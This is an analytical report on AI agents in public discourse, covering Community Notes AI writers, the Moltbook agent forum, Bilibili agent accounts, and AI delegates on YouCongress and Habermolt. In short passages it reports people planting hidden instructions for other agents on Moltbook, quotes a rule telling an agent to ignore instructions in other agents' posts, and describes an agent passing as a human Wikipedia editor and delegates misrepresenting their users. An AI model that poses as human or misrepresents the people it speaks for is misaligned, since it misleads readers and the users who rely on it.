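A note needs only about 10 ratings to become visible, and notes on popular posts collect hundreds more, so neither number measures how many ratings it takes to get a note published. The gap is threefold because AI notes succeeded twice as often and received fewer ratings each, about 55 compared with 81 for human notes. Both differences could come from which posts AI writers see and how late they see them, so the ratio does not show that AI writers would use raters' time three times as well as human writers on the same posts at the same moment.

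Miller and colleagues report a similar gap, with everyone else's notes using nearly four times as many ratings per visible note as the Community Writer's. Some of the gap here is a real saving in ratings, because the Community Writer deletes notes that are clearly failing. Of the ratings people gave to its notes, 29% went to notes that became visible, compared with 17% for the best human writers. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters enjoy seeing their effort lead to a published note and may stay longer as a result. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

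AI writers also waste raters' time. In R Street's data, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, or 16% of all the ratings those notes received. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, volunteers would have spent about 6,900 hours on notes they considered unnecessary.

R Street recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with a strong record. It counted 7,040 AI notes that too few people had rated and projected that about 6,200 of them would become visible if enough people rated them. The projection assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which is doubtful. With this policy, X would probably show more notes, but raters' attention would shift toward established AI accounts and away from newcomers, who have no record. A person's first note would therefore be even less likely to appear.

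### Whether failure discourages newcomers

The last step in Mantzarlis's prediction is that people stop writing notes when theirs are not published. This is hard to test because people who write good first notes may already be keener. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those who scored just below it. These notes should be almost equally good, so a jump at the threshold in the share of newcomers who write again would be an effect of publication.

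The first version of the analysis found that publication made a second note 5% more likely, a figure Indicator reported in 2025. The current version, with data up to June 2026, estimates a larger increase of 9.6 percentage points from a base of about 69%. Its 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, which is too wide to tell whether publication has no effect or a large one.

The uncertainty arises partly because scores change as ratings arrive. A note that ends up below the threshold may have been visible for a while, so the two groups' experiences differ less than their final scores suggest. The researchers adjusted for this, which made their estimate less precise.

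Even a large effect of publication would explain little of the decline in the share of newcomers who write again. The share of notes that became visible fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If publication raises the chance of a second note by 9.6 points, that fall would have reduced the share of newcomers who write again by about half a point (0.049 × 9.6), or by a little over one point using the highest value in the interval. The share who wrote again fell by 13 points over roughly the same period.

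Most first notes fail with or without AI writers, so a further drop in the success rate from AI competition changes the experience of only a few newcomers in every hundred. Repeated failure could matter more, though the data on first notes can't be used to test this. Someone who has written 30 notes that nobody saw has better reason to give up than someone who has written one.

During the outage of May 2025, no notes appeared on X, yet more than half the usual number of contributors kept contributing. This gives some idea of how much visibility matters in the short term. Some contributors may not have noticed the outage, but people also have reasons to write besides having their notes seen. According to Indicator, one study found that many want to correct their political opponents.

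A more direct form of discouragement would not appear in the analysis. Someone who sees a misleading post and finds that an AI has already proposed a good note has no reason to write their own. If it would have been their first note, they never enter the data. This may happen often, because the Community Writer usually proposes its note before other writers do.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X introduced a scheme that keeps people involved in the writing. A contributor with a good record flags a post, an AI drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. The AI then decides which suggestions to use and may publish a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* analysed all 19,146 note versions the scheme had produced by 5 May, covering 10,600 posts.

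| | Collaborative notes | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became visible | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

Human feedback improved the notes. The final version scored higher on average than the first, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. The main problem was a lack of raters. The median collaborative note received five ratings, but a note needs roughly 10 to become visible.

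Revision made the shortage worse because X treats each new version as a separate note whose ratings start from zero, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The researchers propose carrying ratings over from one version to the next. They also suspect that contributors see written suggestions as extra work and that some dislike helping an AI. In about 5% of the suggestions, contributors objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, and the AI rarely acted on those suggestions.

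The 1.8% figure may understate the scheme's success, because a post whose note has five versions can count as four failures and one success. If it counts every version separately, about 345 versions became visible, so at most 3.3% of the posts got a visible collaborative note. That is still a poor result for a process that takes so much effort.

Collaborative notes attracted mainly experienced contributors, even though suggesting a change is easier than writing a note and might have given newcomers a way in. Of the people who rated collaborative notes, 83% had already earned the right to write their own, and they had rated an average of 936 notes, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes.

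Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other proposed note, and the researchers conclude that collaborative notes mostly complement the rest of the system. But each collaborative note starts with a request from an experienced writer, who might have written a note alone if the AI had not been available. In that case, the collaborative note replaced a human note that would have had a better chance of becoming visible.

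### Concentration among AI writers

When X launched the programme, it promised to "broaden the range of voices" fighting misinformation. AI writers' share of visible notes rose from about 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. Indicator found that by May, eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes.

Indicator described the people behind the accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But according to a later paper by Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer runs on several accounts. Given the Community Writer's share of visible notes, X's parent company probably operated many of the eight accounts. Some independent AI writers are much smaller operations. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes one that covers only US elections. Several models draft and check each note, and its builder approves every submission.

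Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product and one of Miller's co-authors, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes proved that people value them. He added that heavy users of Community Notes had asked for features for AI writers, which X then built.

Coleman has a point, because every visible AI note has won approval from raters who usually disagree. But the growing number of visible AI notes also reflects how many notes AI writers submit. A writer that proposes 40,000 notes in four weeks will have thousands published even if raters like its notes no better than anyone else's.

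Human authors never contributed equally either. In 2024 the top 1% wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, but that group included at least several hundred people, each with their own interests and blind spots. When one system writes half the notes, the same blind spots affect half of what readers see.

The bridging algorithm gives only partial protection against this. Raters can reject a slanted note, but their ratings would not reveal whether the Community Writer regularly passed over a subject. If it did, the company that owns the platform would in effect have decided which misleading posts went uncorrected. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI has used the writer in this way, and outsiders can look for such gaps because the company has published the code. People can also still write notes on any post.

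R Street raised a more practical risk, that X would show far fewer notes if a few productive AI writers disappeared. Based on the June figures, switching off the Community Writer would have removed about half of the visible notes at once. The remaining 120 or so a day would have been fewer than people produced on their own the previous autumn and winter. Some contributors displaced by AI writers might return, but newcomers had been leaving sooner even before AI writers arrived.

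## Moltbook and the problem of knowing who is posting

X marks AI-written notes, so outsiders can at least count them. On Moltbook, a forum that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, every account is supposed to be an AI agent, and people may only watch. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, and screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete spread widely on social media. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of this the agents did by themselves.

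### How the forum works

Moltbook copies Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, vote posts up or down and collect karma. They run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model tools, stored memory and a schedule. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent at set intervals to browse the forum and decide whether to post. Each time it wakes, the agent reads SOUL.md, a text file that describes its character.

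The home page that Willison captured at launch lists three steps for joining. The owner sends the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions, the agent registers and sends back a claim link, and the owner posts on X to confirm ownership. A copy of the instructions hosted by the software company LM Studio adds an email check. These steps tie an agent to an X account but do not test whether an AI writes the posts or whether the owner already has many other agents.

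Owners also have a lot of control over what agents say. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the configuration files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Under one set of rules, reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the agent must avoid strong opinions and ignore instructions in other agents' posts. An agent can therefore post unsupervised and still express only what its owner wrote down.

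### What the database revealed

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner.

The average is misleading because a few people registered a great many accounts. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had registered 500,000 with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If Moltbook's total included them, one person held a third of all accounts and everyone else averaged about 59 each.

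Most registered agents also never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that 184,909 of the 1.5 million, about 12%, had posted or commented by 6 October. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 55,932 active agents and 18,651 owner accounts in the first two weeks, or about three agents per owner. Mass registration inflated Moltbook's headline figure much more than it affected the discussion.

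Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people involved, since an owner is only an X account with an email address. In Li's data, 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and some of those probably existed only to claim agents.

People could also post as agents. Anyone with an agent's key could send a post straight to Moltbook's server, which could not tell whether an AI had written it. 404 Media reported that the database exposed everyone's keys, so a stranger could take over any agent on the site. Moltbook closed these holes with help from Wiz, but owners could still type their agents' posts themselves. In February the site added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to let AI in and keep people out. But *When Agents Talk* describes people getting past agent verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents.

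### Telling people from agents by timing

*The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint by Li, tries to identify which accounts had people behind them. Li reasons that an agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. Li measures this regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as ambiguous.

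Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

The method works well on the cases it was designed for, but it can also mistake an agent for a person. These are hypothetical accounts:

| Account | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours | 0.16 | Autonomous |
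| Person prompts posts after gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 18 and 1 hours | 1.75 | Human-influenced |
| Agent wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Agent posts every 30 minutes from a laptop that is on for 8 hours a day | 2.6 | Human-influenced |
| Agent posts every 4 hours for two weeks, except during an outage of almost three days | 1.6 | Human-influenced |

For an agent that posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, the CoV is √(1 − *p*). It counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups, but OpenClaw agents are supposed to decide each time whether they have anything to say.

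The outage in the last row really happened. Moltbook was offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li gives the length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the preprint are almost 68 hours apart. Li says the calculation excludes gaps shorter than one second but does not mention excluding the outage. If the outage was included, many agents that posted at perfectly regular intervals before and after it would have counted as human-influenced.

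This also weakens Li's main check on the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. But accounts that had also posted before the outage may have been counted as irregular only because of it. Elsewhere in the preprint, Li reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart and attributes this to heartbeat agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the claim that human-operated accounts came back first.

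Other evidence is inconclusive. Signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, were not significantly related to timing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied the same threshold of 1.0 to a different sample and classified only 20.1% of agents as human-influenced. A second method flagged 8.8%.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents three agents whose posts carry machine signatures that Lewis says rule out a human puppeteer. Such signatures can show that nobody typed a post, but not how much of it came from the owner's instructions.

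#### Where the viral posts came from

Li searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. Irregular accounts started three of them: AI consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting. An account in the ambiguous range posted the first anti-human manifesto. Li could not classify the accounts that first mentioned secret languages or "my human". The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which included the suggestion that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

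Li traced none of the six to a clearly autonomous agent, but only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were autonomous. If the four first posters that Li could classify had been picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous.

The keyword search is also crude. The first "consciousness" post it found was about error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, and may have been unrelated to the later excitement. Li attributes the anti-human theme to people because it fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, but its share would also have fallen if the theme were a joke that had lost its novelty.

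The evidence against the screenshots themselves is stronger. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared ones to human marketing accounts or found that they showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People were probably involved in much of what went viral. Li wrote the preprint in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain, so its percentages should not be treated as exact.

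### How the agents discuss and vote

Agents mostly reply to posts and seldom get into long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically three deep. A discussion with ten times as many comments was about 12.6 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Some of the difference may come from how agents find posts, since most responded to whatever was new in the feed.

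Attention on Moltbook is very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.49% of posts received about 62% of all comments. Spam accounts for a good part of that, because bots had flooded 0.8% of posts with about 10 million comments, roughly half of the comments the researchers collected. They excluded these posts from their main analyses and still found a few very popular posts and many ignored ones, much as on Reddit.

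Agents differ most clearly from people in how they vote. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Just 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on Moltbook were downvotes, so agents may ignore a bad post but hardly ever push it down the page.

It is less clear whether the agents' opinions converge. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the mix of content settled quickly but stayed varied. Individual agents barely changed in response to votes or to the agents they talked to, and none became a lasting opinion leader. One likely reason is that an agent rereads the same description of its character every time it wakes. However, the study measured how similar the texts were, so two agents that disagreed about the same topic could look alike. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites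 work in which agents shifted their content towards what got upvotes. To find out whether agents come to agree, someone would have to ask the same agents the same question repeatedly.

### Moltbook since the launch

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined the company's AI research division. By then the forum claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

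Moltbook is still running but is much less active. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. In early October, agents were writing several tens of thousands of comments and roughly 10,000 posts a day, down from nearly 43,000 posts on 31 January. Only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

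### Who is behind an account

Forum operators who want to trust votes have to know how many accounts share an owner. During Moltbook's second week, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments collected up to that point, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which led Li to suspect a single operator. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a filter for repetitive text could have missed them.

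Agents that pass for people, as the covert commenters on r/ChangeMyView did, cause a different problem, because even one such account makes readers misjudge whose experience they are hearing about. An agent called Tom wrote articles on Wikipedia until editors grew suspicious and blocked it. In the blog post that Lewis quotes, Tom complains that the editors didn't want to discuss its edits, only whether a human was behind them and who that person was. They had good reason to ask, because an encyclopedia needs someone who can take responsibility for mistakes.

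People who pose as agents mislead readers about what AI does when left alone. They can also publish threats or advertising and blame an AI. The deception matters most on a site like Moltbook, whose appeal is that people aren't supposed to take part.

Many accounts don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. An owner might write an agent's character, leave it alone for a week and then dictate one post. An agent that openly represents a named user is another case, because readers know whose views it is meant to express.

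### What each remedy would stop

| Remedy | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI accounts | Confusion about agents whose operators are honest | Operators who leave the label off | Checking accounts and hearing appeals |
| Registration of each agent to an owner | Agents that nobody answers for | Throwaway owner accounts, and people who write their agent's posts | Some loss of anonymity for owners |
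| Proof that each account belongs to one person | One person with many accounts | People who lend or rent their account to an AI | Privacy, and the exclusion of people who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Limits per owner | Flooding by a single owner | Owners with several identities | Restrictions on people with good reasons to run many agents |

Labels are the easiest of these to introduce and the easiest to evade. They are still worth having, because most operators of useful bots have no reason to hide. But readers could not tell from a label reading only "AI" whether an agent chose its own words.

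A limit on agents per owner is only as effective as the check on each owner's identity. In the earlier example of a Reddit-style vote, sixteen extra accounts were enough to reverse the order of two comments. With a limit of three agents per owner, an operator would need six owners to run that many agents. On Moltbook that means six X accounts and six email addresses, which would barely slow anyone down. If each owner had to be a different, verified person, the operator would need to recruit five accomplices.

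Four accounts flooded Moltbook with about 118,000 comments in a day, or one every three seconds from each account. Limiting the number of accounts would not have stopped them, but a cap of 100 comments a day per account would have held them to a total of 400.

Proof of personhood, meaning evidence that each account belongs to a different person, is the strongest protection for vote counts and the most intrusive. CAPTCHAs can't provide it, since AI agents solved every type in recent tests that Lewis cites. The alternatives include identity documents and scans of the face or iris, which many people will refuse to give a discussion site. Even a perfect check that a person owns an account wouldn't show that the person wrote its comments.

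A platform could verify each owner once, allow as many agents as the owner likes and count all their votes as one. Extra agents would then not distort a tally, whatever model they run on. Comments would still need labels, because this would not help a reader who wants to know whether a moving personal story is true.

### Agent accounts on Bilibili

Bilibili, a Chinese video site built for people, now faces these choices. *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond* (Lucia, 2026) reports that accounts with names like "Big Fat Fish" and "Little Flying Whale" post videos, tag one another in the comments, reply and exchange likes. The first video from one of them, "DeepSeek Whale Girl in Operation", drew more than three million views. As of late November 2026, Bilibili was asking users for feedback on how to handle such accounts.

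Some viewers already use an open-source browser extension called the "Big Fat Fish Removal Plan" to identify suspected AI accounts and mark, collapse or hide their comments. Users had no such control over Meta's 28 AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta removed in January 2025 after people complained that they could not block them. But the extension works only in the browser where it is installed, so the likes that the agents give one another remain on the site and can still influence what everyone else sees. A person whom the extension mistakes for an AI may also never find out why some viewers have stopped replying.

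Lucia suggests labels that separate AI-generated accounts, characters managed by people and more autonomous agents. The distinction between the last two will probably be hard to enforce, because even researchers with millions of Moltbook posts could not reliably tell which agents were acting alone. Bilibili could more easily require each agent to have a registered owner and stop counting likes between accounts with the same owner. This would do little if the accounts belong to many different fans, and nobody has yet published figures on who runs the agents or whether people comment less when agents are present.

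## Delegating votes and opinions to AI: YouCongress and Habermolt

Every delegated vote or opinion on YouCongress and Habermolt stands for a particular person, who can overrule it. Both platforms therefore depend on these votes and opinions matching what that person thinks, whereas nothing on Moltbook ties an agent's posts to its owner's views. YouCongress users can delegate their votes to other people, and for a time they could delegate them to AI models of public figures. Habermolt gives each user an agent that writes opinions and ranks proposals while the user is away. Delegation can bring in people who would otherwise have no say, but its errors are easy to miss because the person most likely to notice them is absent.

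### Inherited votes on YouCongress

YouCongress is an open-source opinion polling site started by Hector Perez Arenas. Its polls have no legal force but are meant to show politicians, companies and other users what people want. Users can vote directly or pick a list of delegates, much as they would follow accounts on social media. If a user does not vote in a poll, the site counts that user as voting with the majority of their delegates who did. For example, if three delegates vote in favour and two against, the site adds a vote in favour for the user. Users can override their delegates by voting directly.

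Delegates who skip a poll do not count in that poll, so a climate activist who never votes on AI has no influence over followers' votes on AI.

Polls on YouCongress used to open with opinions written by AI "digital twins" under the names of public figures. *My hopes for YouCongress.com*, a post by an outside user written while the twins were live, says that the twins also voted and that users could delegate to them. The user thought they did an "ok-ish" job of reflecting what the figures had said in public. A twin could become an opinion leader because people might follow it for its name.

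Suppose 1,000 people follow the same five delegates and do not vote on a proposal themselves. Four of the delegates are people, who are split two to two, and the fifth is the digital twin of a well-known economist who would support it. Another 1,200 people vote directly.

| | Twin votes as the economist would | Twin gets the economist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 3 for, 2 against | 2 for, 3 against |
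| Inherited votes | 1,000 for | 1,000 against |
| Direct votes | 500 for, 700 against | 500 for, 700 against |
| Result | 1,500 for, 700 against | 500 for, 1,700 against |

One wrong answer flips 1,000 votes and reverses the result. The majority rule gives some protection, since the twin's answer changes the majority only when the other four delegates are evenly split. If each is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 37.5% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of supporting the proposal, it happens about 5% of the time. A twin that answers wrongly therefore does the most damage on divisive questions, where a poll is most useful.

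The effect of a wrong answer also depends on whether followers choose the same delegates. If the twin were the only delegate the 1,000 people shared, its wrong answer on a divisive question would flip roughly 375 votes. If their lists were identical, it would flip either all 1,000 votes or none.

Checking a twin is hard when the public figure has never discussed the question. A model asked for Greta Thunberg's view on climate change has plenty of material to draw on, but it can answer just as confidently about pension reform. Public figures could log in to correct or switch off their twins, but only if they knew the twins existed. The outside user suggested letting people rate how well a twin represented the real person and weighting the ratings with an algorithm like the one behind Community Notes. That would catch answers that seem wrong to everyone, but a twin that matched a popular misconception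 about the person would still score well.

YouCongress removed the digital twins in September 2025 and now relies on sourced quotations for public figures' views. An AI finds the quotations and people verify them. Readers can look up the words behind a delegate's position, which they could not do with a twin. Someone still has to decide whether a quotation supports the exact proposal in the poll, and the speaker may have changed their mind since. If a delegate has no relevant quotation, followers lose that delegate's vote. That seems better than counting a guess as the fifth vote, although the remaining four delegates can tie.

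### How Habermolt's agents take part

Delegates on Habermolt speak for their own users. The agent first interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a plain text memory, which it uses in every deliberation. A heartbeat then wakes it at intervals the user sets, much as on Moltbook, and it can take part in deliberations without the user's knowledge. It looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements.

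Users who care about a particular question can ask for an interview on it first. They can also connect their own OpenClaw agent.

The interview gives the agent influence before it writes anything. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who built the platform, give an example from a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent who is asked about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but the same parent will lean against one if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This is an illustration rather than a measured effect, but it shows how an agent could report an answer accurately and still misrepresent its user, who might have reached a different view after hearing both questions.

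### Choosing a statement with the Schulze method

Habermolt picks the group's statement with the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that the Debian software project also uses. The method compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one by a majority wins, but sometimes no such statement exists.

Suppose nine agents rank three statements about social media for under-15s:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
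|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban it | Require parental consent | Pass no new law |
| 3 | Require parental consent | Pass no new law | Ban it |
| 2 | Pass no new law | Ban it | Require parental consent |

The ban beats parental consent 6 to 3, parental consent beats no new law 7 to 2, and no new law beats the ban 5 to 4, so each statement loses to one of the others.

The Schulze method resolves the circle by counting indirect wins. A path is a chain of pairwise wins from one statement to another, and its strength is that of its weakest win. The path from the ban to "no new law" goes through parental consent, with wins of 6 and 7 votes, so its strength is 6. The path back is a direct win with a strength of 5, so the ban beats "no new law". The ban also beats parental consent, because its direct win has a strength of 6, while the path back, through "no new law", has a strength of 5. The ban therefore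 wins overall, which in effect sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities, the one that preferred "no new law" to the ban.

Markus Schulze, who devised the rule, lists "clone-independent" among its properties in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). This means that near-copies of a statement do not split its support and cause it to lose. This helps when language models write the statements, since they may propose the same idea several times, but it does not protect against duplicate voters.

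When a new statement arrives after agents have submitted their rankings, Habermolt places it in the middle of each ranking, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position. An agent that had ranked four statements A, B, C, D now has A, B, E, C, D, and can move E at a later heartbeat. Until agents review it, the new statement beats any statement that most of them ranked in the lower half and loses to any that most ranked in the upper half.

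These placeholder positions count as real votes. The platform's data contain exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, possibly because agents seldom went back to reconsider or because the software overwrites old rankings.

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and Habermolt then recalculates the winning statement. There are no rounds, so a group's agreed statement can change while none of its members is online.

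### Opinions that sound alike

When Low and colleagues described the platform in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar opinions within the same deliberation were, again using embeddings:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an outside agent, such as OpenClaw | 0.747 | 107 |
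| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Longer memories did not seem to help, and opinions based on them were, if anything, slightly closer to the others in the same deliberation. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents express the model's default view of a topic instead of the user's.

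The comparison with interviews is weaker than it looks in the table. It includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and users were not randomly assigned to interviews. People who asked for one may have had more distinctive views, or picked topics on which opinions vary more. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users alone cannot explain the gap, but their data do not rule this out. The repeated opening is harder to explain this way, because 36 people are unlikely to have started their answers with the same four words.

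### Why many similar delegates may count for few

If delegates share a model's habits, a large number of votes can contain little information about what people want. Suppose each of *n* delegates gives an imperfect report of its user's view, and the errors of any two delegates have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their reports is then only as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

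The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each report has variance σ² and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of *n* reports has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, because averaging doesn't cancel the part of the error that all delegates share.

With 54 delegates and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 54/27.5, or about 2.

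| Delegates | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 35 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 159 | 62 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many join. With a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, a million agents would count as no more than ten independent ones.

Errors that agents share can distort results even if each agent is usually right. Suppose 54 agents each misreport their user's opinion 10% of the time. If they err independently, about five votes on each question will be wrong, and most results will stand. If they all make the same mistakes, all 54 votes will be wrong on about one question in ten.

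The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The text similarity of 0.745 is not an estimate of ρ, because opinions that share an opening phrase can support opposite policies, and opinions with no shared phrases can lead to the same vote. Agents that represent their users well will also vote alike when those users agree. To estimate ρ, researchers would need users to answer the same questions themselves, and would then check whether the agents tend to be wrong together. Nobody has published such a test for Habermolt.

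The 1,000 inherited votes in the YouCongress example are an extreme case because they contain only the positions of five delegates. But the followers chose those delegates and know who they are. Habermolt users have not chosen to share a model's default opinions with everybody else, and may not notice that they do.

### Agreement on vague statements

A group statement should be one that members recognise as their own and that somebody could act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether the profile of each agent's user fitted the new statement better than a baseline written by a single model from all the opinions. They also scored how actionable each statement was from 1 to 5. A call for AI systems to be "transparent and accountable" gets a 2, while a 4 requires a named actor, a specific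 action and a binding detail such as a deadline.

| Method | Win rate against the baseline: GPT judge | Claude judge | Actionability: GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model with a basic prompt (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

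Habermolt's method produced the most representative statements, and a single model instructed to be specific produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, because naming who must do what by when gives some members a reason to object. Changing the counting rule made little difference, so the Schulze method did not cause the vagueness of Habermolt's statements.

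The conflict between usefulness and representativeness is much clearer in the GPT judge's scores than in the Claude judge's. The GPT judge scored the specific statement at 0.26 for representativeness and Habermolt's at 0.62, while the Claude judge scored them at 0.87 and 0.93. By the Claude judge's scores, a group could get a much more useful statement that is almost as representative. Both sets of scores are predictions based on users' profiles, and the users did not rate the statements themselves.

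Habermolt's agents are instructed to rank vague statements low, yet its statements scored strikingly low for actionability. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, which bland statements win because nobody objects to them.

### Who corrects the agents

Habermolt's main safeguard is that users can correct what their agent said. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had revised one, despite a weekly email in which a language model picked out the action most likely to misrepresent the user and linked to the page for changing it.

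A low revision rate could mean that the agents were mostly accurate, or that people did not check the agents' work. Low and Duys favour the second explanation, because they think people will not check when the outcome does not affect their lives. Higher stakes might bring more users back, but would also give people more reason to manipulate the result. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises another possibility, that people who help build their agent may come to trust it too much.

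Users explained only a few of their corrections. Some softened claims that the agent had put too strongly, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one complained that they could not understand the opinion published in their name. Habermolt's instructions may have caused some of these problems. It instructs agents to open with a clear claim, to avoid words like "however" and never to present both sides. These rules were meant to prevent bland summaries, but they make people with qualified views sound more certain than they are.

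Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always help. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent revised its draft to acknowledge this but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

Correcting an agent's memory only affects what it writes afterwards. If an agent has misstated its user's view of nuclear power in 20 deliberations, the user has to find and fix all 20. Mistakes by the most active agents therefore take the most work to correct. The platform's records also can't distinguish a user correcting a mistake from a user who has changed their mind, so they can't be used to measure how often the agents were wrong.

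Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, collects accounts of citizens' problems through a chatbot. The chatbot drafts a summary of what each citizen describes, and the party receives it only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a workshop held in Seoul in July 2026, describes this as a way to reduce AI bias. Habermolt now treats a user's silence as approval, but under such a rule it would treat silence as abstention. Since few users revise anything, many opinions might then never appear, and the platform would lose much of the scale that makes delegation attractive.

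### What makes a representative faithful

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging a representative by the outcome it leads to. Requiring an agent to reproduce its user's exact words would be too strict, since spelling and style do not affect a decision. It would also be too lenient in one respect, because small differences can add up over several rounds of discussion. They therefore compare what happens when the people take part with what happens when agents replace some or all of them:

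gap = the largest difference, over the decision procedures considered, between the expected payoffs with the people and the expected payoffs with their representatives

A payoff here is how much a participant would agree with the final outcome. The smaller the gap, the more faithful the representatives.

To test whether models could meet this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used data from 1,662 sessions with the Habermas Machine, involving 2,290 people in the UK in groups of three to five. They trained language models of two sizes to write the participants' criticisms of the mediator's draft statement. They then replaced either one participant's criticism or everyone's with the models' versions, in sessions whose questions and participants the models had not seen in training.

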